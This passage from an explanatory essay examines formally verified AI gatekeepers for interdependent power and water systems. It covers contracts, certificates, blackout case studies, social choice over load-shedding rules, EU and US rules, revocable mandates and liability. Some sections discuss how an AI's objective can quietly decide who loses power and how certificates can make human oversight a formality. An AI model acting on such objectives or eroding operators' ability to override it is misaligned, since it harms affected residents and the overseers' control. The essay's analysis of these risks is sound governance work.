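Now suppose a power station takes its cooling water from the same tank, as part of the demand of 15. The water gatekeeper guarantees water if there is power, and the grid gatekeeper guarantees power if there is water. Both guarantees hold when there is neither water nor power, so together they don't prove that either service will run.

The argument has to advance in time. Suppose each side's promise for the next hour depends only on what happened up to now:

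- If the grid has kept its promise until hour *t*, the water company keeps its own until hour *t* + 1.
- If the water company has kept its promise until hour *t*, the grid keeps its own until hour *t* + 1.

If both promises hold at the start, they hold in every later hour. A first failure would have to follow hours in which both sides kept their promises, and the contract rules out a failure in that case.

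The tank makes this delay possible because it keeps water flowing for three hours after a power cut. If the pump fed the power station directly, with no tank, power and water could fail at the same moment, and the argument wouldn't work. The argument also doesn't explain how to restart the two systems after both have failed. Restarting them requires a generator that can start without mains power or water from the tank.

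The contract also doesn't cover a broken promise. If a storm cuts the power for four hours, the water level may fall to 5, and the power station loses its cooling just when the grid needs the station. A better contract would also specify what each side does when a breach looks likely. The grid operator could warn the water company after two hours, when the level may be 35. If the company could then halve demand to 7.5, the tank would last two more hours instead of one.

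### Proofs for continuous systems

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for joining systems that have contracts. A component has a condition φ on its state, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. Its certificate has to establish two facts:

- If φ is true now and the input satisfies α, then φ is true after the next step.
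- If φ is true, the output satisfies γ.

To join several components, engineers check that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. The theorem then covers the whole system without anyone having to examine all its states together. Components can rely on each other's guarantees in a circle because each component's output depends only on its current state, so a signal takes at least one step to go around a loop.

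Voltages and pressures change continuously, and two systems that each settle down after a disturbance can keep disturbing each other. For such systems, Capucci and Myers use an energy-like function *V* that satisfies

rate of change of *V* ≤ α(input) − κ(*V*).

Here α(input) is an upper limit on how strongly the outside world can push the system away from its resting state, and κ(*V*) is how strongly the system pulls itself back.

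For a simple example, let *V*₁ and *V*₂ measure the disturbance in a grid and a water network, and suppose that

rate of change of *V*₁ = −*V*₁ + *cV*₂
rate of change of *V*₂ = −*V*₂ + *cV*₁.

The number *c* measures how strongly each system disturbs the other. Adding the equations shows that the total disturbance changes at a rate of (*c* − 1) times itself. With time in hours and *c* = 0.5, it falls by 39 per cent an hour. With *c* = 1.5, it grows by 65 per cent an hour, although either system alone would lose 63 per cent of its disturbance in that time. An analyst who studies each system on its own can't distinguish these cases.

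Capucci and Myers use a function called the slack to record how much of the systems' pull the connections use up. The slacks add up as engineers connect more systems, and the combined system can be proved to settle only if enough of the pull is left over. ARIA funded this work, which is so far theoretical. In the only worked example with continuous equations, the first system affects the second but not the reverse. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

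*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) solves the different problem of combining controllers that act one after another, each with a certified probability of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. The certificate works like the one for the spare generators, except that its expected value must keep falling until the system reaches its target. If its value in every unsafe state is at least λ times its starting value, the probability of failure is at most 1/λ. The paper tightens this limit by accounting for the many steps the system needs to reach an unsafe state. In one comparison with λ = 100, the guaranteed probability of success rises from 99 to 99.87 per cent.

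In the experiment, a simulated agent has to cross nine rooms without hitting a wall while random noise disturbs its movement. The method couldn't certify a single controller for the whole journey, but it certified a route in three legs, with success probabilities of at least 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to about 33 per cent. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the legs aren't independent, because each guarantee holds from every state in which the previous leg can successfully end.

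A similar method might suit the restart of a grid, where engineers start a generator, then the pumps, then a power station. But if each of ten stages had a 99 per cent guarantee, the whole restart would have only a 90 per cent guarantee. The method also needs a known model of how the system moves and a plan without loops, so it can't cover a grid and a water network that continually affect each other.

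### Shields for several agents

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends the shields that protect a single learning agent to systems with several agents. Each agent has its own shield, which relies on guarantees from other agents, and the agents don't have to communicate while they operate. One example is a line of cars with automatic cruise control. However, the researchers have to supply the guarantees themselves, and the method doesn't fit the power station and the tank, because it needs an order in which each agent relies only on earlier ones and they have no such order.

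*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that takes one safety rule for a whole group of agents and searches for sets of individual duties that together imply it. Suppose two batteries share a cable with a limit of 100 kilowatts. Each could stay below 50, or one could stay below 30 and the other below 70. A learning program then chooses the certified division that performs best, without weakening the shared rule.

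*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) uses contracts of this kind for each link in a computer network. A queue that holds *q* packets and may receive up to *A* more must send at least *q* + *A* − *Q* to stay within its limit *Q*. With 80 packets waiting, up to 30 arriving and a limit of 100, it must send at least 10. The packets it sends may arrive at the next queue, so the framework adds a contract for the traffic on each connection between subsystems.

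*VACS* (2026) applies contract-based shields to groups of reasoning agents, but its guarantees require all agents to act in synchronised rounds. This timing requirement may be the hardest part to transfer to infrastructure. A grid may have to respond within a second, while a water company may adjust its pumps once an hour. Their contract has to specify how old a message can be before the recipient stops relying on it.

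### Texas, February 2021

During a severe cold spell, Texas power stations ran short of gas, and some gas facilities lost the electricity they needed to produce it. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, averaged 34,000 megawatts of generation outages for more than two days, nearly half of its highest winter demand. Operators in Texas and neighbouring states cut off up to 23,418 megawatts of customer demand, the largest such cut in American history.

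Some of those cuts hit the gas industry. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), gas production facilities lost power mainly because of damaged power lines and these deliberate cuts. A gatekeeper that treats the gas supply as fixed could make the same mistake. Suppose a grid is short of 1,000 megawatts and each megawatt it cuts stops enough gas equipment to disable *r* megawatts of generation. After the first cut it is short of 1,000*r* megawatts, and so on, so the total it has to cut is

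1,000 / (1 − *r*).

The total is 1,250 megawatts if *r* is 0.2 and 2,000 megawatts if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, cutting off customers never closes the gap.

A contract could protect gas facilities from planned power cuts, but those cuts weren't the original cause of the fuel problems in Texas. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had failed or lost output by 14 February, the day before ERCOT began cutting off customers. Wells and other gas equipment had frozen, so the contract would have failed on the gas side too. Both gatekeepers would have needed to model the same cold weather, because separate promises about power and gas offer little protection if one event can break both.

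### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its usual security calculations that morning, which meant it should have survived the loss of any single major component.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, calls this the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Many generators help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. They also disconnect to protect themselves if the voltage gets too high. A generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other generators may disconnect too.

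The three main losses came within 20 seconds:

| Time | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts in five provinces |

Two seconds after the third loss, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the continental grid.

A simple model shows how protections that work individually can fail together. Suppose ten generators are set to disconnect at 435, 436 and so on up to 444 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 435, the first generator disconnects and the voltage rises to 437. Two more then disconnect, raising it to 441. Another four disconnect, raising it to 449, and the last three follow. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only half a kilovolt, the cascade would stop after the first generator.

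In effect, the Spanish grid had a contract under which the operator kept the voltage within limits and generators stayed connected within them. ENTSO-E found that the normal upper limit could reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators could disconnect. It also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. Enlit adds that some generators measured the voltage away from the point where they connected to the grid, or disconnected without any delay. A proof that relied on the written requirements would therefore have had the same flaw as the American models with wrong inverter settings.

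Remedies for one problem also made another worse. Earlier that day, French and Spanish operators had damped power swings between regions, but their measures raised the voltage, which stayed within limits. The voltage had at times been low during the swings, so operators had disconnected shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and couldn't reconnect enough of them in time. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

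The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to stop the frequency from falling, but it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers can even make high voltage worse, because lines that carry less power tend to push the voltage up. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that load shedding worked correctly on its own network but that the company lacked the information to assess what had happened on local ones. A gatekeeper for the national grid would have the same difficulty checking whether local networks had kept their promises.

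### Überlingen, July 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger aircraft and a cargo Boeing 757 collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend, seconds before their TCAS issued an instruction to climb.

| Aircraft | Controller's order | TCAS advice | What the crew did |
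|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Tupolev | Descend | Climb | Descended |
| Boeing 757 | None | Descend | Descended |

TCAS coordinates its advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The controller also planned to separate them, by having the Tupolev pass below. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller couldn't see the TCAS advice on his screen and repeated his order to descend.

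International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. This rule is useful because both crews know it in advance, and it favours the system that coordinates the two aircraft directly. A rule that always favoured the controller would also have made clear which instruction to follow, but the controller's order to one aircraft could still have conflicted with the automatic advice to the other.

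### Priority between gatekeepers

Infrastructure gatekeepers need similar rules, but a simple ranking may not be enough. Suppose the tank is at 40 units and the grid can avoid a four-hour blackout only by switching off the pump for an hour. A rule that always puts water first would keep the pump running until the blackout stopped it, and the tank could run dry. Switching the pump off for an hour leaves at least 25 units, so the water gatekeeper should protect the water supply by allowing the shutdown.

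The lower-ranked gatekeeper also needs a proof that its system stays safe when the other gatekeeper overrides it. The contract for the tank provides one by limiting how long the grid can keep the pump off and requiring enough stored water to cover that time. Without such limits, a priority rule would protect the higher-ranked system but could let the lower-ranked one fail.

Each gatekeeper must also be able to determine which order is in force if the connection between them breaks. A time limit on every override would help. For example, the pump could restart automatically after an hour without a renewed order. The grid gatekeeper's proof would have to account for such restarts, since many pumps restarting at once could overload a line.

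### Sharing a proof without sharing the system

A contract lets utilities keep most of their data private. The water company needs to know that no outage will exceed three hours, but not how the grid operator will ensure this. Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified model applies to the real system if the system's detailed behaviour always matches the model. The grid operator could therefore publish a simple model of the pump's power supply and keep its map of lines and customers secret, but the water company would still need evidence that the simple model matches the detailed one.

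A zero-knowledge proof could provide that evidence. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose every line near the pumping station needs maintenance on one of three days, and the operator wants to prove that two neighbouring lines are never out on the same day without revealing the schedule. They repeat the following steps:

1. The operator randomly swaps the names of the three days and locks the new day for each line in its own digital envelope.
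2. The water company chooses two neighbouring lines.
3. The operator opens those two envelopes, and the company checks that the days differ.

Because the operator swaps the names each round, the company sees only two different random days and learns nothing about the real schedule. If one of 100 neighbouring pairs breaks the rule, the company has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it in each round. The operator's chance of going undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

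In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, this approach extends to any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly. In principle this includes a gatekeeper's certificate, but producing the zero-knowledge version may take too long for grid decisions that are due within seconds. The approach would be easier to use for contracts, which utilities can prove in advance.

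Neighbours can't find mistakes in a model they can't see. Secrecy can also hide a shared dependency. For example, the water company's backup generator and the grid's restart plan might rely on the same fuel supplier without either side knowing. An independent auditor with access to both models could look for such dependencies and register a digital fingerprint of each model. Later zero-knowledge proofs would then have to be about the models the auditor inspected.

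### One gatekeeper for both systems

A joint gatekeeper could model the grid and the water network together. Its model would include the fact that switching off a pump lowers the water level in the tank, and the gatekeeper wouldn't give the two systems conflicting orders. But the model would be much larger. If each system has 1,000 states, the pair has up to a million, and ten such systems have up to 10³⁰. Contracts avoid this growth, which is the main mathematical reason to use them.

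A joint gatekeeper could also take down both systems at once. Suppose any gatekeeper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and a failure in one system spreads to the other with probability *q*. With separate gatekeepers, the chance of losing both systems is about

2 × 0.001 × *q*.

With a joint gatekeeper it is 0.001 if a failure always disables both systems, so separate gatekeepers are safer by this measure when *q* is below one half. The comparison leaves out losses like the one in Spain and Portugal, where protections can work as their owners set them and still cause a collapse together. If the contracts missed such an interaction and it caused a collapse once in 500 days, the joint gatekeeper would be safer for any *q*.

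The best arrangement is probably to keep the gatekeepers separate but have engineers test the contracts against a joint model beforehand. That model doesn't need to produce decisions in seconds, and an intruder who takes it over can't use it to operate any equipment. The utilities would still have to give somebody enough data to build it.

### A trial with two infrastructures

A convincing trial would connect a small water system to a small power grid that depends on it for cooling. Separate teams would each build one gatekeeper from the contract alone, without seeing the other team's models. This would test whether the contract contains everything each side needs to know.

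The engineers would first cut the pump's power for exactly three hours, restore it for four and a half, and cut it again, and the level should stay above its limit throughout. They would then break the contract with a four-hour cut to see whether each side's emergency plan works without relying on the other's promise. They should also disturb each system slightly and measure how much of the disturbance reaches the other and comes back, to check whether the real connection is weaker than the proof assumes.

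Other runs would reproduce the three accidents. A simulated cold spell would reduce the fuel and water supply together, several generators would disconnect on high voltage, and an operator would give an order that contradicts one gatekeeper. In some of these runs, messages should arrive late or not at all. The trial should also include restarting both systems after both have shut down, because a proof that assumes both are working at the start doesn't cover this case.

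Engineers would then test a joint gatekeeper and good conventional controls on the same events. If a system became unsafe while both sides were keeping the contract, the proof or one of its models would be wrong. If the systems became unsafe only after one side broke the contract, the proof could still be correct, but the engineers would need to know how often such breaches happen in practice, because a contract that utilities break every winter offers little protection.

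## Who writes the mandate and who answers for it

Even if two gatekeepers passed such a trial, somebody would still have to decide which customers lose power in a shortage. A proof that a set of cuts keeps the grid running doesn't show that anyone had the right to impose them. That right has to come from a law, an election or the consent of the people affected. It has to cover the specification in particular, which sets how much risk is acceptable, whose power is cut first and which harms count.

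### Three safe ways to share a shortage

Suppose a city is 100 megawatts short for six hours. Each of its three districts uses 100 megawatts, so one district has to be off at any given time. North has 40 residents on home ventilators with batteries that last four hours. East has a glass factory, and any cut longer than an hour ruins its furnace. The specification requires supply to match demand, every line to stay within its rating and the hospital to keep its power.

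| Rule | North off | South off | East off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take turns | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| B: cut the district with the least business to lose | 6 hours | 0 | 0 |
| C: take turns, but spare the factory | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0 |

The verifier certifies all three rules, although Rule A ruins the furnace and Rule B could kill people in North. If engineers add a limit of four hours per home, Rule B no longer passes. If they also require protection for the furnace, only Rule C remains, and residents of North and South may ask why they have to lose power for a factory.

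A specification that treats each shortage separately can also allow the same district to lose power every time. Over five such shortages in one winter, Rule B would leave North without power for a total of 30 hours, while the other districts would have no outages.

If the specification permits all three rules, the AI chooses among them according to its objective. An AI that minimises lost business will choose Rule B, so whoever wrote that objective has decided who loses power.

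### Why a vote may not settle it

North prefers A to C and C to B because it wants the shortest power cut. South prefers B to A and A to C for the same reason. East keeps its power under both B and C, so it prefers either to A, and it prefers C to B because C protects the ventilator patients. If the districts vote on two rules at a time, with one vote each, A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. Whichever rule the city adopts, two of the three districts would prefer a different one.

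*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) relates this problem to Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Somebody therefore has to choose which condition to give up, though the theorem doesn't rule out fair decisions.

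A single number is easier to agree on. Suppose five residents propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours as the longest permitted cut. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last resident exaggerates and says 24, the average rises to 7 but the median stays at 3. Under the median rule, nobody can gain by lying about their ideal limit, as long as everyone prefers a limit closer to their own ideal. A limit of 3 hours would rule out B, but the city would still have to choose between A and C.

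Specifying acceptable risk usually takes more than one number. In a 2024 call for research on these questions, Dalrymple suggests societal risk curves, which nuclear and aviation regulators use to compare how often accidents happen with how many people they kill. One curve might allow accidents that kill *N* or more people up to 0.01/*N* times a year, and a stricter one up to 0.01/*N*² times. A gatekeeper whose failures kill ten people once in 2,000 years would meet the first limit but not the second. Choosing a curve requires a judgment, which can't be derived mathematically, about how much worse one large disaster is than several small ones.

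### What ARIA's sociotechnical teams have produced

The call offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget, for up to 18 months of work from March 2025. ARIA chose six teams, whose subjects include public deliberation, the governance of AI laboratories, and ways to verify safety without revealing private data. The clearest results so far are in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

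*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies when a group consents to an option. One example is which actions an automated grid may take without human approval. Voters rank the options and mark the ones they accept. The group can reject an option because too few people accept it, because it falls too heavily on a minority, or because everyone accepts another option.

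For the second reason, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. Let *n* be the number of voters. A group of *s* voters can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than

1 − *s*/*n*

of the options to it. In a second version, the number of people who accept the option replaces *n*, so a minority has more power against an unpopular option.

Suppose 100 residents vote on ten load-shedding rules. The 20 who live in North rank the rules identically and reject the three they rank lowest. Any other residents who object have unrelated reasons.

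| Rule, in North's ranking | First version | Second version, 80 accept the rule | Second version, 60 accept the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Second worst | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Third worst | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A simple majority would allow all of them. The first version can also, oddly, allow a previously blocked rule when more people who dislike it join the vote, because *n* rises and North's group becomes a smaller share of the voters. The second version avoids this because new objectors don't add to the number who accept the rule.

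Dong and colleagues tested the methods on data on elections, kidney allocation, self-driving cars and AI answers to ethical questions, and on synthetic votes. In the kidney data, a majority threshold let through an option that a minority should have been able to block in 37 of 60 cases. The first version of the veto let through options that less than half the voters supported in all 60. The second version made neither mistake in any dataset, as the theory guarantees.

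None of the data concerned power cuts. The method also assumes that voters are honest, but North could gain power by claiming to reject rules it could accept. Drafting the list matters as much as voting on it, because the utility could weaken North's veto by adding options. If the utility added ten rules that North liked even less, North would prefer only 9 of the 20 rules to the one it used to rank last, and neither version would let North block that rule when 80 people accept it.

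The second version may also reject every rule, for example if none has majority support. That could be a good reason not to build an AI gatekeeper, but during a shortage some district still has to lose power.

### Bargaining over a mix of rules

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives a method for seeking a compromise that every stakeholder accepts, where the final choice can be random. Each stakeholder answers yes or no to a proposed set of odds for choosing among the options. If someone refuses, their answers to further yes-or-no questions determine exactly which odds they would accept, and a new proposal follows. The process ends with odds that everyone accepts or a proof that none exist.

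Suppose the city chooses randomly between Rules A and C, applying Rule A with probability *p*. On average, North and South are each off for 3 − *p* hours and East for 2*p* hours. If North and South accept at most 2.5 hours and East at most 1.2, any *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfies all three. If East accepts at most 0.8 hours, *p* can't exceed 0.4, so no value of *p* satisfies everyone. Choo and colleagues argue that people should respond to such a result by improving the options. For instance, the city could pay for a generator at the factory.

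The method evaluates a lottery by its average result, which can be misleading here because the furnace is ruined the first time Rule A applies, however good the average was. The method also requires questioning every stakeholder at least once, and a single refusal prevents agreement, so it would suit three district councils better than a million residents.

Some decisions have to be made before the bargaining. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the first collective decision is whether to use AI for the job at all. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get. But somebody has to decide who votes on the weights, somebody has to decide who makes that decision, and so on. In practice, an elected council or a regulator with a legal mandate has to end this regress.

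### Deliberation and the choices nobody foresaw

Supporters of this approach believe that people can settle most such questions in advance if they have time to discuss them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) claims that the technology to do this with very large groups already exists. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that deliberative polls typically have 200 to 500 participants, and proposes using AI to summarise many more contributions, with each summary linked to the comments behind it so that participants could object if the AI misrepresented them.

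Larger groups don't guarantee that the right people take part. In a city of a million, a random sample of 500 has about a 2 per cent chance of including even one of the 40 ventilator patients. Organisers would have to invite them deliberately, which again means deciding in advance whose interests are at stake.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a general limit of social choice methods, which seem unable to settle whose interests count, how to measure them or how to combine them. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) adds that when a society really disagrees, its preferences contain no instructions for an AI, and any choice will be contentious.

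Emergencies make this worse because they force choices that nobody discussed beforehand. In February 2021, as extreme cold reached Texas, the US Energy Department allowed power plants there to exceed their pollution limits for a few days. A gatekeeper with those limits in its specification would have blocked the extra power, while one without them would have let plants exceed the limits at any time. An official with legal authority made the exception, and people knew whom to hold responsible.

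*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who leads one of ARIA's teams, and his co-authors. They want AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would benefit the people the agents work for. This would stop a utility from using its AI to break the law, but in Texas the gatekeeper would also have needed a secure way to learn that the law had temporarily changed.

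Deliberation is therefore most useful for lasting priorities, such as whether ventilator patients come before factories. For everything else, participants can agree on a default and on who may depart from it. Without such an agreement, a city will leave the choice to its engineers or to the AI's objective.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

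The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. People must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it, but the Act doesn't require them to approve each action. For infrastructure, companies generally assess their own compliance.

The definition of a safety component creates two uncertainties for gatekeepers. The Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a gatekeeper that only defends against hackers may escape the duties. A company could also argue that its AI isn't a safety component because the verified checker prevents any harm the AI might cause. No court has settled whether that argument works. If it does, a company could gain a large legal advantage from a proof whose specification no one has examined.

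The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, released it in December 2025 (NSA, 2025). This voluntary advice covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and says that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. It holds humans responsible for physical safety and doesn't mention formal proof, so under this advice a proof certificate doesn't replace the human.

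Older rules for particular industries already allow automatic action:

| Rules | Where people must decide | Credit for formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to override and stop the system | No special credit, but a proof can support the documentation |
| US–Australian guidance | A person should normally be involved in active control | Not mentioned |
| North American grid standards | Certified operators run the control rooms, but automatic schemes cut off customers when frequency falls | No special credit |
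| US aviation rules | The pilot in command has final authority | Yes, for software |
| US nuclear rules | Licensed operators handle the controls, but protection systems shut the reactor down automatically | Case by case |

Aviation regulators give the clearest credit for formal analysis. Those in the US and Europe accept DO-333, a 2011 industry standard that lets developers use formal analysis in place of some software tests. Developers still have to run tests on the actual hardware. Canada's nuclear regulator went further and made the Darlington plant's licence depend on formal checks of its shutdown software.

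These precedents support the use of a small, fixed checker much more than the use of a learned controller. In both industries, engineers could trace the software to written requirements, which they can't do for the weights of a neural network. Automatic schemes on grids and in reactors also follow fixed rules that people approved in advance, so they are a precedent for a short list of permitted actions but not for an AI that weighs one district's losses against another's.

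### A mandate that people can take back

A utility can responsibly give an AI authority only if it can also withdraw that authority. A named person has to own the mandate, and needs the power to end it without a committee meeting and a switch that works even if the AI and its supplier are unreachable. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and ask operators to check whether a product can run without a permanent connection to the supplier.

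Withdrawal also has to leave the system in a state that people can manage. Unless an attacker has control, the gatekeeper should first fill the water tank enough to give staff the two hours they may need to take over.

If the mandate expires every year unless the utility renews it, its supporters have to show that it still deserves renewal. Without an expiry date, the mandate continues until somebody objects, and critics have to collect the evidence, usually without access to the data. The review should finish well before the expiry date, which shouldn't fall in midwinter, when losing the AI would be most disruptive.

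The logs should record what the AI proposed, which version of the specification applied and which other certified actions were available. Without the alternatives, nobody can tell whether the AI had to cut North's power or chose to. The EU Act requires operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but unfair patterns can take longer to show. Suppose one of the three districts is cut in each shortage, and all three are supposed to have an equal chance. North would then be cut in at least 8 of 10 shortages only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so such a record would be strong evidence of bias. At three shortages a year, collecting that evidence would take more than three years.

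An appeal can't stop a cut that has to happen within seconds, but it can put a patient on the protected list before the next one or force the utility to reconsider a rule. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but not when the AI is used in critical infrastructure. It also exempts these systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment that many public bodies must carry out. A city would therefore have to create its own appeal route, with a reviewer who doesn't work for the utility and a deadline for answers.

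CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A utility could also hold unannounced drills and run the system by hand one day a month, which would reduce the AI's working time by about 3 per cent. If staff can't take over within the two hours assumed in the mandate, the utility should raise the tank's minimum level or suspend the mandate. It also has to employ enough people, because a control room that has cut its night shift from six people to one can't go back to manual control, however skilled that person is.

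### Liability after a certified action

Suppose the city adopted Rule B, the gatekeeper followed it exactly, and a ventilator patient in North died in the fifth hour. The certificate was valid and no equipment failed. The people who chose the rule should answer for the death, since they decided that a six-hour cut was acceptable. If the verifier had certified a rule that broke the specification, the verifier's developer would be the obvious defendant. If the grid's model had been out of date, whoever had to maintain it would come under scrutiny.

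A proof can help allocate blame because it lists the assumptions it depends on, and investigators can check which of them failed. It can also help a defendant by making the harm look unavoidable. An injured person would need expert help to show that a certified action rested on a bad rule.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive reduces this difficulty for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. A court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a proof that it met its specification isn't a complete defence. But the patient's family would still face the question of whether the harm came from a defective product or from the city's lawful decision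 about who should lose power.

Some victims may have no claim. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on dark stairs during New York's 1977 blackout. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the electricity company owed him nothing, because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. The court wanted to limit the company's liability, even though a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent.

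An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so someone must still be responsible when an AI is given authority. Before switching the gatekeeper on, a utility could agree with its suppliers and insurers on who pays for each kind of failure, and set up a fund for people harmed when everything works as specified. The fund would also let those who choose Rule B see what it costs.

### When a proof makes a bad rule look good

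*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that developers can use the language of safety and verification to create a "veneer of safety" even though society has never agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Formal proofs are especially open to this misuse because few people can check them and the word "proof" makes the question sound settled. A councillor who hears that Rule B is "provably safe" may not realise that the specification does not cover home ventilators.

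Operators face a similar pressure. If they override a certified action and cause harm, they will have to explain why they ignored a proof, but if they let it go ahead, they can point to the certificate. Staff may then stop objecting even when they can see that the rule is wrong, and human oversight would become a formality.

A utility can counter this by publishing each certificate with a plain statement of what it leaves out. For Rule B, the utility would state that the grid stays stable and the hospital keeps its power, but that some homes may be without electricity for six hours. Engineers would sign the proof, and the council would sign the list of whose power is cut. The utility should also protect operators who override the gatekeeper in good faith, and investigate harm as thoroughly when operators followed the gatekeeper as when they overrode it.
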